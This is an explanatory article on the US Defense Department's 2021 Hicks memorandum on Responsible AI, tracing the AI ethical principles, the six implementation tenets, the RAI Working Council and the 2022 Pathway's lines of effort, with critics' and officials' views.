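# The Pentagon's 2021 Memorandum on Responsible AI

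## Why did the Pentagon want rules for responsible AI?

The Hicks memo is a three-page order on artificial intelligence (AI) that the US Department of Defense (DoD) issued on 26 May 2021 under the title *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (Department of Defense, 2021). Kathleen Hicks, who signed it, was then deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. She reaffirmed five ethical principles for AI, set six priorities for putting them into practice and ordered a plan. The principles date from fifteen months earlier, when DoD wanted AI quickly and had just found out that some of the people able to build it did not want to.

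### The turn to AI and the Google protest

In June 2018 DoD founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to coordinate AI work across the armed services and the rest of the department. DoD's first AI strategy followed eight months later, according to *AI Ethical Principles* (2020), a commentary that Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote for RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Rivalry with China and Russia drove much of this, but the strategy also listed leadership in military ethics and AI safety among its five pillars, and DoD promised in it to set out principles for lawful and ethical use. In the defence authorisation act for 2019, Congress also required the official who coordinated DoD's AI work, in practice the JAIC's director, to help develop ethical and legal policies for AI in operations.

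Project Maven made the need for rules urgent. The DoD program used machine learning, software that learns patterns from data, to pick out people and objects in drone video. Google worked on it until 2018, when employee protests led the company to drop out. Other companies took over the work, according to the Associated Press report in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, so DoD kept the capability. But it had reason to worry about the next contract, because most new AI came from commercial firms and neither DoD nor its traditional suppliers controlled it.

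Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's director, later told reporters that if DoD had had ethical principles when it launched Maven, and had explained openly what it was doing, "maybe we would have had a different outcome", according to an AFP story reposted by CIMPLE (2020). He may be right, but engineers who objected to any military work would have been unlikely to change their minds because DoD promised to do it carefully.

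The technology also raised concerns. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020), an article for the Arms Control Association, lists three: that autonomous weapons might break the laws of war as human oversight shrank, that algorithms such as face recognition carried biases, and that nobody could easily find the flaw behind a bad result.

### The Defense Innovation Board's study

In July 2018, DoD asked the Defense Innovation Board to propose principles for AI. The board was an independent committee of outside advisers chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Klare's *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019) reported that the request came from Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, and followed a revolt by workers. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) described the guidance as meant to show the public and possible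 partners in Silicon Valley that military leaders took the ethics of AI seriously.

The Defense Innovation Board's study took fifteen months. The Board planned expert meetings at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, each with a public session. The Harvard public session, due in January 2019, didn't take place because a government shutdown had closed the office that publishes the government's official register, where federal advisory committees must announce their public meetings. Members of the public spoke at Carnegie Mellon in March and at Stanford in April, and others sent comments through the Board's website. The Board received almost 200 pages of public comments and input from more than 100 experts, according to its October 2019 proposal, *AI Principles*.

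The participants in the Defense Innovation Board's discussions included some critics. The supporting document to the Board's *AI Principles* names, among others, a policy adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI), Klare, and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare. The Board noted that participants did not necessarily endorse the result. Some members of the public asked for a pre-emptive international ban on autonomous weapons, but the Board's twelve recommendations do not include one.

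The Board consulted DoD before finalizing the draft. It held a classified session to challenge the principles and an exercise to test them on realistic scenarios, and more than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians closely examined the text. The Board wrote that their comments helped it refine the principles "without compromising mission effectiveness".

The Board presented its proposal at Georgetown University on 31 October 2019. The recommendations were non-binding, as Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* noted. Mark Esper, who had succeeded Mattis as secretary, adopted the principles in a memorandum of 21 February 2020, and DoD announced them three days later. A DoD news item on the Hicks memo, *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, says DoD was the first military in the world to adopt such principles.

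### The five principles

The wording changed between October and February. Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers, who he said had kept the "spirit and intent" of the draft, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). Changing the Board's "should" to "will" in describing what DoD would do strengthened the whole list, but other edits weakened it.

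Under the "Responsible" principle, DoD personnel will exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. A program therefore needs to know who is responsible for each stage of a system's life. The Board reasoned that an AI system is a tool without legal or moral standing, so people have to be responsible for it, and they can be only if they know enough about it. For example, a commander who orders her operators to use a targeting aid needs training and information on how it behaves. The draft also made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted text omits that word.

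Under the **equitable** principle, DoD will take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". For example, if a service uses machine learning to choose whom to promote, and the past promotions in its data were skewed, the program has to look for that skew and correct it. The Board avoided the word "fair" because DoD does not want its fights to be fair. It also did not object to all bias, since a targeting system should lean heavily towards combatants and away from civilians. Its draft called for avoiding bias that would harm people. The adopted principle uses "minimize", which is weaker than "avoid", but it covers more kinds of bias because it does not mention harm. It is also the principle that later came under political attack.

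The **traceable** principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, how DoD develops it and how it operates, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. A team that buys an image classifier might require a datasheet recording where the training pictures came from and how the supplier labelled them, and keep a log of who uses the classifier and for what. The Board had required this understanding only of "technical experts". Shanahan reasonably cited the change to "relevant personnel" as an example of DoD going further than the Board, since operators and commanders are rarely technical experts.

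Under the **Reliable** principle, each AI capability will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and DoD will test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Suppose a model predicts when engines will fail. If its maintainers update it with new data from the field, they have in effect made a new model, and the old test results are weak evidence of how it will perform. The Board acknowledged that the available methods could not yet fully meet this principle, calling traditional testing techniques insufficient for systems that keep learning after deployment. It also wanted the level of assurance to rise with the stakes and be highest for systems on which lives depend.

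Under the "governable" principle, DoD will build AI systems that do their intended job, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or deactivated if they behave in unintended ways. For example, an image-recognition system that encounters conditions it wasn't built for might return the decision to an operator or stop.

The edit to this last principle drew the most attention. The draft called for "human or automated" disengagement, and DoD cut those words. Navy Times said the change could be contentious. It was a smaller change than it seems, because the Board's phrase was already a compromise that an automatic cut-off with no person involved would have satisfied. The adopted text doesn't specify who or what switches a system off, although Klare read it as giving that ability to human operators. The Board had also considered requiring that DoD be able to disable every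 AI system completely. It decided against this because DoD already owns non-AI systems that it cannot turn off or call back after a certain point, and a stricter standard for AI could constrain it.

A less obvious cut may matter more. The Board had written of "unintended escalatory or other behavior" because it worried that AI systems on opposing sides could react to each other faster than leaders could find a way to back down. It suggested safeguards like the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange. The Pentagon shortened the phrase to "unintended behavior", which still includes escalation but no longer alerts program managers to it.

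### What they added to existing law

DoD already had rules for war and for weapons, and the principles left them all in place. The law of war, the treaties and customs that govern armed conflict, binds people, not machines, so a commander owes civilians the same protection whether or not software helped find the target. A weapon that uses AI must still pass a legal review, which checks that it is not calculated to cause unnecessary suffering and is not inherently indiscriminate. Since 2012, DoD Directive 3000.09 has also required designers of autonomous weapons to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

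None of that helps much with promotion software or a model that forecasts demand for spare parts. Even for weapons, the 2012 directive deals with autonomy rather than AI, and a weapon can have either without the other. The Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, published on 24 February 2020, described the department's existing ethical framework as technology-neutral and enduring, but added that AI "raises new ethical ambiguities and risks". The principles were meant to address these in both combat and non-combat uses. Hicks likewise wrote in 2021 that the principles "build on and complement" the existing frameworks. They therefore did not forbid any class of weapon that the law allowed.

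### "Ethics-washing"

The principles drew immediate criticism. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) complained that they put no restrictions on the use of AI in warfare and did not explain how DoD would reduce bias. Suchman, who had sat in on the Board's consultations, told the Associated Press that she worried the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", and that the word "appropriate" was open to many interpretations.

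The Board took the word "appropriate" from the 2012 directive. To support it, the Board quoted American diplomats who told a 2016 meeting on autonomous weapons that no single level of human judgment suits every system, because the right level depends largely on the weapon, the setting and how close civilians are. That is a decent reason not to set a fixed level in a principle, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what level is appropriate for a particular system.

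Shanahan answered that the principles were deliberately broad, because specific restrictions would go out of date and constrain soldiers, and that the specifics would come separately. He promised procurement guidance, technological safeguards, organisational controls, risk mitigation strategies and training. The JAIC, which was to lead the work, had hired an AI ethicist. Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles* (2020) reported that, according to officials, a subgroup of an AI steering group would write the implementation guidelines, though the officials would not name who was in charge. For industry, Shanahan had in mind using "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they planned to abide by the principles. Such language doesn't bind suppliers, and the critics were right on this point. Shanahan acknowledged that devising the principles "was the easy part".

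By October 2020 the JAIC had a Responsible AI subcommittee and a pilot course, Responsible AI Champions, that trained DoD staff to apply the principles over the life of a system. But it could only advise the armed services and other parts of DoD, not give them orders. Lamberth's RSIS commentary quotes a 2019 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that the JAIC had no "directive or budget authorities".

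### What a deputy secretary's memorandum can do

As deputy secretary, Hicks could give orders to the organisations that received her memo. She addressed it to senior DoD leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (which run US military operations), and the directors of defence agencies. The memo named the JAIC as coordinator and gave other offices tasks with deadlines.

The memorandum has little force outside DoD. It is an internal order, not a statute, and it gives no one else a right or remedy, so a contractor's employee or a civilian harmed by a faulty system could not sue under it. It sets no penalty for an office that ignores it, and later leaders can amend or cancel it by issuing another memorandum. The Board had anticipated this last problem. Its first recommendation was that the JAIC propose formal policy issuances "to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. Esper adopted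 the principles by memorandum, and Hicks, serving under a different president, reaffirmed them in another.

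## What did the Hicks memo order?

Hicks's memo applied the Department of Defense (DoD) AI Ethical Principles to "all DoD AI capabilities, of any scale", for warfighting and business alike. They therefore cover both a drone that picks out targets and a program that sorts invoices. Hicks wanted DoD to build the principles into its organisation and culture as well as its technology. She used the name Responsible AI (RAI) for this approach to designing, developing, deploying and using AI.

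Her reasons were largely practical. She wrote that a "trusted ecosystem" would improve military capabilities and build confidence among users, troops and the American public. She also argued that leadership in military ethics and AI safety would encourage responsible AI abroad and strengthen partnerships. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI)*, a 2022 fact sheet from the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, stated the foreign-policy motive more bluntly, calling RAI "a source of soft power in an age of great power competition". The argument from military advantage was likely to win over commanders, but it gave them less reason to support RAI if they concluded that it slowed DoD down.

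Hicks discussed trust again in a speech on 22 June 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Defense Secretary Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2021), she said that operators had to trust the outputs of AI systems, commanders had to trust the systems' legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the public had to trust the values DoD had put into them. Each group needs different evidence. For example, test results might satisfy an operator but not a citizen who never sees them.

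### The six tenets

Hicks set out six "foundational tenets" for putting RAI into practice. Each is one sentence long, so a great deal depended on the plan that would follow.

For RAI governance, Hicks asked for "disciplined" structures for oversight and accountability across DoD and within each component, meaning each military service, command or agency. She also asked for clear policies and incentives for people to adopt them. DoD needed the policies because officials had missed their February 2021 deadline for guidance on applying the principles, as FedScoop's *Department of Defense AI ethics principles still lack implementation guidance* (2021) reported. Oversight within the components mattered because they developed most of DoD's AI. Lieutenant General Michael Groen, who had succeeded Shanahan at the JAIC, said in June that most AI running specific systems was "service-developed or service-led",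 according to Defense Daily.

The warfighter trust tenet concerns soldiers who must decide whether to believe a machine. Hicks asked for education and training, and for a framework of test and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). TEVV checks whether a system meets its specification, does what its users need and performs acceptably in realistic conditions. She wanted the framework to include real-time monitoring, algorithm confidence metrics and user feedback.

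Real-time monitoring means checking a system while it is in use. For example, software might raise an alert when a classifier starts receiving images unlike those it was tested on. A confidence metric is a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. If a classifier labels one vehicle a tank with 95 percent confidence and another with 55 percent, the operator knows to look again at the second. The metric helps only if testers have compared it with the system's real error rate, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. User feedback lets operators report mistakes that the other checks miss.

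Tests before delivery can't do this job alone. Brian Molloy, an Army major, gave reasons later that year in *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He estimated that a self-driving car would need 255 million accident-free test miles to show that it matched human drivers. Roads supply plenty of examples, but a combat vehicle will encounter very few Russian T-90 tanks before it has to recognise one in battle. Molloy also warned that an operator may believe an unreliable system is working normally.

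Hicks wanted AI that was "trusted and trustworthy", but a system can be one without being the other. Training may raise soldiers' trust in a system without making it any better, and a good confidence metric will sometimes give them reason to trust it less.

The third tenet, AI product and acquisition lifecycle, covers a system from first design through purchase and service. Hicks called for tools, policies and guidance that would work the same way across DoD, based on systems engineering and risk management. In practice, engineers would look for what could go wrong at each stage and design against it, instead of leaving ethics to a final check. Starting early makes sense, as Molloy explains, because the user of an ordinary weapon makes most of the moral choices, while an AI developer settles some of them in advance by setting the system's rules and limits. Restrictions on use come too late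 to change the choices the developer has already made.

The JAIC had started work on the tools. It had tried out a model card (a short record of how a trained model was made) on one project and was working on a harms analysis and a risk assessment, according to its *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. At DoD's 2021 AI symposium, it asked outside experts for knowledge, tools and services to advance all six tenets, according to the CDAO fact sheet.

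The fourth tenet, requirements validation, concerns the formal statements of what a new system must be able to do. Contractors build to these requirements and testers test against them, so a supplier has little reason to provide anything the requirements omit. Hicks told DoD to include RAI in "all applicable AI requirements", among them those that went to the Joint Requirements Oversight Council. The council was a panel of senior officers, led by the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that approved requirements for systems that mattered to more than one service.

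This tenet could have done more than the others to change what DoD bought, because it applied to the requirements that suppliers have to meet. But Hicks did not explain which requirements were "applicable" or who would decide, so a program manager could argue that hers were not.

The responsible AI ecosystem tenet extends beyond DoD to other government bodies, universities, industry and allies. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Stanley-Lockman (2021) observed that it is the only tenet that explicitly names international engagement. She explains that this matters to defence ministries because allied forces that build and authorise AI on different legal and ethical assumptions may be unable to operate together. If some countries set a higher bar for the systems they contribute, their partners may also feel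 that the risk to life is not shared equally.

DoD had a forum for this work, the AI Partnership for Defense, which the JAIC had launched with 13 nations. It was also ahead of its allies, none of which had yet followed it in adopting principles. The tenet's other aim, to "advance global norms grounded in shared values", is much harder to measure.

For the AI workforce, Hicks asked DoD to "build, train, equip, and retain" people who understood RAI. DoD had few of them. The JAIC's Responsible AI Champions pilot had put 15 people, all from the JAIC, through nine weeks of study, according to JAIC (2020). DoD counted more than 600 AI efforts, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *DoD Policy Calls for “Responsible AI” in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The other tenets depended on this one because DoD needed people to write the requirements and run the tests.

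### The orders and the RAI Working Council

Hicks gave the JAIC's director five months to complete the main work through a new RAI Working Council. The council's main product was to be a strategy and implementation plan, which DoD called the Pathway.

| Due date | Time allowed | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2021 | 14 days | Offices name their council members |
| 9 July 2021 at the latest | 30 days after the naming | The JAIC trains the members |
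| 24 August 2021 | 90 days | The council produces an initial Pathway |
| 23 September 2021 | 120 days | The council reports on acquisition |
| 1 October 2021 | Fixed date | The council presents a plan for RAI talent |
| 23 October 2021 | 150 days | The council produces the final Pathway |

The Pathway had to contain "executable and practical actions" based on the tenets, with timelines and, where applicable, metrics. The talent plan had to identify the skills DoD needed in both a small group of RAI experts and a much larger workforce that understood the basics.

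The acquisition report had to recommend ways to bring RAI into AI requirements, the buying process and supply chain risk management. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s AI Center Aims to Advance ‘Responsible AI Literacy’* (2021) reported that Congress's latest defence authorisation act also called for an assessment of DoD's ability to buy ethically developed AI. The supply chain element was newer. The Defense Innovation Board had considered whether DoD could trace its data sources, but Stanley-Lockman noted that Hicks was asking a broader question. For instance, if a contractor builds on another company's model, DoD may know little about how that company trained it.

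Hicks drew the council's members from across the Pentagon:

- the military departments, the Joint Staff and US Special Operations Command;
- the under secretaries' offices for acquisition, research, policy, intelligence, personnel and the budget;
- the general counsel, the inspector general, the privacy office and the director of operational testing;
- the chief data officer, the chief information officer and the office that assesses what programs cost.

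Other components could join if the JAIC approved. Special Operations Command was the only combatant command on the list, so most of the headquarters that would use AI in a war had no guaranteed seat.

Each member had to be a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equivalent rank. People at that level know how their offices work and can get a draft through them, but they usually can't commit their organisation's money or overrule a general. The JAIC's existing subcommittee of about 50 people had met monthly since March 2020. Hicks added deadlines, a list of offices that had to take part and the authority of a deputy secretary.

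Hicks described the council as an "initial" working body and left its future role to be defined in the Pathway. She did not say how often it should meet. In October 2026, after the council had ended, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was still recommending in *Artificial Intelligence* that DoD define roles and set a meeting frequency for its RAI forum.

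The work began on time. According to FedScoop's *JAIC completes draft of AI ethics implementation guidance*, the JAIC briefed Hicks in late August 2021 and promised the final Pathway for October. DoD did not issue it until June 2022.

### Coordination without a veto

As coordinator, the JAIC had to "develop, assess, and report on" RAI across DoD, but Hicks did not give it the power to stop a system. If the Army had fielded an image classifier with no record of its training data, the JAIC could have reported this and tried to persuade the Army to act, but it could not have imposed a penalty. No official had to approve an AI system as consistent with the principles before troops used it.

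The Hicks memo was less strict than DoD's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires senior officials to approve certain weapons before development and again before fielding. Hicks did not require such approvals for AI in general.

She provided no money either. DoD was asking Congress for $874 million for AI in the 2022 financial year, according to Perkins Coie, but the memo does not reserve any of it for RAI. Council members could ask the budget office's representative for funding, but they would have to compete with every other request for money.

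Lawyers at Perkins Coie nevertheless advised contractors to take the memo seriously. They expected DoD to write the principles into contract requirements and to consider RAI when choosing between bidders. They had some evidence for this, since the JAIC had already included the principles in recent purchases of testing and data services. These measures would have let DoD enforce the principles against suppliers, who can lose a contract, but would have done less to change the military services' own conduct. They also depended on contracting officers who had yet to receive instructions.

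Press coverage was more restrained. *Pentagon No. 2 reaffirms artificial intelligence principles, establishes 'Responsible AI Working Council'* (Doubleday, 2021) presented the memo as the Biden administration carrying forward a Trump-era policy. FedScoop treated it mainly as a new deadline for overdue guidance. Barbara McQuiston, DoD's acting head of research and engineering, said the memo "puts us on a strong foundation", according to Defense Daily's *Autonomous, AI-Enabled Tracking of Mobile Targets Demonstrated*.

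There were reasonable arguments for starting loosely. Alka Patel, who led the JAIC's work on AI ethics, argued in January 2021 that people across DoD needed to understand the subject before it issued policy, "at least if we want it to be meaningful and impactful". JAIC reported that she wanted central direction that DoD could update and that let the services choose their own methods. Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, told FedScoop that implementation would look like a "diffuse set of policies, procedures, offices, organizational knowledge" and that no single document could provide it. He added that the world's best AI researchers had not solved the problem either.

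Approving a system also requires a standard for it to meet, and DoD had none for many systems. Molloy found few published standards for how reliable an AI system should be. Comparing AI with human performance does not provide a clear standard, because people and machines fail at different things. A soldier who can identify a tank in a photograph may miss it under fire, so it is unclear which human score an AI system has to beat.

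Molloy wanted DoD to screen every project. Under his proposal, DoD would start with a written report on the project's ethical issues, weighing the expected benefits against the risks. If the risks were too great, DoD would narrow the project or drop it. Systems that supply targeting information or could endanger safety would then go through a formal process under an ethics committee, while low-risk business software would move ahead quickly. Autonomous weapons would stay under the 2012 directive.

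Such a screen has a weakness, since sponsors have an incentive to overstate their projects' benefits. But it removes much of the reason to wait. DoD did not need an agreed reliability score to ask who was responsible for a system, what data had gone into it and whether anyone could switch it off. Hicks could have required those answers in 2021 and left the harder standards for later.

Patel's approach also relied on firm policy arriving once people understood the subject. In March 2022, Lamberth still described the application of RAI as "nascent" in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice*. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, a DoD directive and an instruction meant to set out the department's AI policy and the responsibilities of the JAIC's successor were still drafts in June 2024.

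## How did the 2022 Pathway turn the tenets into tasks?

Hicks signed the Pathway on 21 June 2022, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’* reported, and DoD announced it the next day, eight months after her deadline. It has 47 pages and 64 "lines of effort", DoD's term for numbered tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO Introduces Toolkit for AI Ethical Compliance* (2023). For each tenet, which the Hicks memo covered in a single sentence, the Pathway sets a goal, lists tasks and names the offices that must carry them out.

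### The delay and the move to the CDAO

DoD does not seem to have given a public reason for the delay. In September 2021 a JAIC spokesman told FedScoop that the RAI Working Council would deliver the final version on schedule. Then the office in charge changed. On 8 December Hicks announced that a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) would take over from the JAIC on 1 February 2022, according to the US Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). She wanted the officer's staff, also called the CDAO, to be fully operational by 1 June.

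The reorganisation probably explains much of the delay, since a plan issued in October 2021 would have assigned much of its work to an office that was about to disappear. It may not explain all of the delay, because the Pathway was already more than six weeks late when Hicks announced the change.

The CDAO was a stronger office than the JAIC. It took in the Defense Digital Service, the chief data officer's staff and Advana, a data analytics platform, and its head reported directly to Hicks. It could also write policies that assigned responsibilities to other parts of DoD. A second memo of 1 February, the US Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), put the CDAO in charge of policy on RAI and on AI assurance, the work of showing that a system performs as it should. But the under secretary for research and engineering kept the lead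 on AI policy from basic research through early prototypes, the stages when developers make many of the choices that RAI is supposed to influence.

In the meantime, contractors got some guidance from the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for DoD. In November 2021 it published RAI guidelines covering planning, development and deployment, as RSIS noted.

### Trust as a reason to go faster

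The Pathway says the DoD's "desired end-state for RAI is trust". It argues that soldiers will not make good use of a system they distrust, and that the public will not support one it distrusts. Testing, training and clear lines of responsibility give people grounds for trust, so these measures should speed up adoption.

There was some basis for this. Chris Meserole, who led AI research at the Brookings Institution, told Defense News that some commanders in the field were reluctant to use new technology because they did not trust it. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’*, Gregory Allen, a former JAIC strategy director then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said that DoD generally lacked mature procedures for proving that an AI system was fit for critical jobs. Unless it built up its testing capacity, he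 said, promising systems would have to wait to be tested. Allen's argument is stronger because it holds even if soldiers are eager to use AI.

The Pathway uses the word "trust" dozens of times without clearly defining it. Jane Pinelis, DoD's chief of AI assurance, told DefenseScoop that her field tries to avoid the word and prefers "justified confidence", which rests on tests and metrics. When she speaks of a soldier's trust, she measures it by whether the soldier uses the equipment. Use is easy to count, but a soldier may use a bad system because he has orders to or has nothing else.

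Merel Ekelhof, an exchange officer at the CDAO, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that DoD should treat its AI Ethical Principles as "force multipliers" rather than obstacles. Sometimes they will be obstacles, at least for a while, because testing can delay a tool that a commander wants soon. Pinelis came close to admitting this when she said that "we don't need to be the fastest", only fast enough, and better.

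### Central guidance, local execution

The CDAO was to provide guidance, tools and testing expertise, while the components carried out most of the work on their own systems. DoD avoided uniform rules because it held that RAI "will not succeed with a set of rigid, one-size-fits-all requirements", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon’s long-awaited ‘Responsible AI’ pathway highlights flexibility, ‘trust’*. The effort should depend on a system's risk, its technical maturity and where people will use it. A program that sorts invoices needs less scrutiny than one that finds targets, and a laboratory prototype needs less than the same software in a combat unit.

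This is sensible engineering, because any fixed checklist would have been too demanding for the invoices or too lax for the targets. But it lets the people running a project, who have schedules to meet, judge how risky it is.

Diane Staheli, the CDAO's RAI chief, was to run the implementation day to day, and Pinelis was to give executive-level guidance, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'*. Pinelis oversaw both the RAI and testing divisions, so the staff working on ethics were in the same directorate as people who could measure whether a system worked.

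### The 64 lines of effort

The tasks are spread unevenly across the tenets. The goals below follow Ekelhof's summary.

| Tenet | Lines of effort | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| RAI governance | 16 | Continuous oversight that takes account of how people use each system |
| Warfighter trust | 10 | Operators who know the technology well enough for justified confidence |
| AI product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | Attention to risks from the start of a project, without losing pace |
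| Requirements validation | 4 | AI that meets operational needs and addresses its risks |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | 12 | A shared understanding of RAI at home and abroad |
| AI workforce | 13 | Staff who understand AI well enough to apply RAI in their own jobs |

The governance and workforce tenets account for 29 of the 64 tasks, so much of the Pathway is about organisation and people. This fits the Hicks memo's aim of changing DoD's culture as well as its technology.

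Under the governance tenet, the RAI lead in each component had to report to the CDAO. Within six months, the leads were to describe any significant barriers to meeting the RAI requirements, such as poor hardware or software. Within a year, they were to submit model use cases, best practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk. The failure modes could be the most valuable of these, since a flaw in one service's image classifier may well exist in another's, but they are also what a component has least reason to share.

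The main task under warfighter trust was to build the TEVV framework from the Hicks memo. This was part of the assurance work that Hicks had assigned to the CDAO, in collaboration with the research under secretary and the director of operational testing. Meserole welcomed the framework but warned that it is not always clear how to test machine learning, so scientists do not always know how their systems fail. He said the wrong failure at the wrong moment could start a conflict or escalate a crisis.

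For the lifecycle tenet, the CDAO was to build an acquisition toolkit with the offices of the under secretaries for research and for acquisition. The toolkit would contain criteria for evaluating AI products, advice to industry on meeting the principles, and standard contract language. Contracting officers could then copy tested clauses into an agreement instead of writing their own.

The Pathway gave requirements validation only four tasks, although it covers the documents that determine what suppliers build. Under one, the CDAO would work with the privacy office, the Joint Staff and the military departments on a repository of common AI uses and system designs. A team that needed software to spot ships could then start from what another team had already written. In DefenseScoop, Kim Crider, a retired major general then at the consulting firm Deloitte, singled out a different task, using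 a memorandum from the Joint Requirements Oversight Council to change how DoD sets requirements. Such a memorandum could reach programs whose staff would not use the repository.

The ecosystem tasks extended beyond DoD. The CDAO and the research under secretary's office, for example, had to give the White House a ranked list of gaps in RAI research. They hoped the list would encourage the National Science Foundation and other civilian agencies to fund the missing research, including research that DoD needed but did not fund itself.

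The workforce tasks began with a plan to use standard personnel codes to identify and track DoD's AI experts. DoD would then analyze which skills it still lacked. The CDAO had little authority over this work, because Hicks's second February memo left talent management with the under secretary for personnel and described the CDAO as only "an advocate" for the digital workforce.

### An illustration: software that recognises targets

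The tasks were meant to support each other, which is easier to see in a single hypothetical project. Suppose the Army wants software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video for a human operator to check.

The Army first writes requirements that testers can check (line 4.2). For example, it might require the software to find 90 percent of tanks at two kilometres, with no more than one false alarm per hundred images, and to meet both figures in both snow and summer. A requirement that the software "accurately identifies enemy vehicles" would be too vague to test.

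The contract comes next (3.1.1), with clauses that let the government run independent tests, require the supplier to provide training and documentation, and set out immediate remedies if DoD cannot use the product in line with the principles. The clauses also settle who has rights to the data. Without those rights, the Army might have to go back to the supplier every time it wanted to retrain the model or investigate a mistake.

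The supplier then delivers data and model cards (3.2.1). The data card shows that nearly all the training pictures come from deserts. Testers working under the common framework (2.1.1) therefore collect pictures from snowy fields, and find that the software marks one tractor in five as a tank. The Army can use the contract's remedies, or limit the software's use to places like those in its training data.

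If the Army chooses to limit the software, the operators have to know. Their manual lists where the software is unreliable (2.2.1), and a written procedure covers how to deactivate it and continue without it (2.2.2). After fielding, monitoring detects changes that no earlier test could have covered (2.2.3). For instance, an enemy might start using a new kind of camouflage net, and the share of tanks the software finds might drop from 90 percent to 70.

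Finally, an operator notices that her unit has stopped checking the marks and now treats each one as a confirmed target. The software is working as designed, so monitoring may not reveal the problem. She needs a way to report it (1.1.6), and the Army still has to decide what to do with her report.

The four requirements tasks matter more than their number suggests, because each step depends on the ones before it. If the Army's requirements leave out snow and the software fails in snow, the supplier has still met its contract, and the Army may have to pay for the repair.

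### A question where a review might have been

In line 1.4.1, DoD asked the CDAO and other offices to explore whether it needed a procedure to check that weapons using AI were consistent with the principles, and whether existing legal reviews could help. DoD had adopted the principles more than two years earlier but had not yet decided whether to require such a check.

Allen opposed a separate process. He told DefenseScoop that DoD should build RAI "into — not on top of" the institutions that already keep its conduct lawful and safe. Those institutions have the staff and authority that a new review board would need.

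Michael Meier, the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, explained in another post for the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* why legal reviews of weapons were not enough to implement responsible AI. The Army's rules generally call for a review early in development and another before the first production contract, so lawyers may not see the choices made in between. He also noted that lawyers are not ethicists. His most important point was that many military AI systems are not weapons, and so never get a legal review.

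Meier's example was Project Convergence, a series of Army demonstrations that began in 2020. A ground station called TITAN turned satellite and other data into targeting data, a program called Prometheus identified targets, and another called FIRESTORM matched them with available weapons. Together they cut the time from sensing a threat to choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. In 2020 FIRESTORM found six ways to strike a particular target, and in 2021 it found 21. Because a commander still decided whether to attack, none of the three counted as a weapon. The imaginary drone software above could escape review for the same reason.

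This gap is serious because a commander who receives 21 options in 20 seconds depends heavily on the software that produced them, even if she makes the final choice. Meier acknowledged that extending legal review to such systems might be too burdensome, so he instead proposed a senior AI ethics team of policy leaders, technologists, lawyers and ethicists.

Ekelhof argued that no single review, however thorough, can make AI responsible, because responsibility runs through the work of engineers, buyers, testers and commanders. She is right that one review is not enough, but that does not mean DoD could do without one. Inspectors still check an aircraft before it carries passengers, even though its designers think about safety throughout their work.

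DoD also committed to addressing AI ethics in its upcoming update of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The update would help with weapons that select targets themselves, but not with most software that advises people.

### Few dates and no new money

The Department of Defense's 2021 memo called for timelines and, where applicable, metrics. The Pathway includes estimated timelines, but many of its tasks have no date. An office can describe an undated task as under way for years, and an auditor has little to measure it against.

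Components also had to find their own staff and money for their tasks. A service that took RAI seriously would therefore have to take funds from something else, which it could avoid by doing little. DoD planned for the assistant secretary for legislative affairs and the CDAO to write a strategy for dealing with Congress, which Crider thought could help draw attention to the need for resources.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings told DefenseScoop that many of the Pathway's ambitions conflicted with DoD's computer systems and security rules. Shared repositories need cloud computing and do not work if each office keeps its data to itself. David Spirk, DoD's former chief data officer, expected a significant shortage of people with the technical skill to measure and fix problems.

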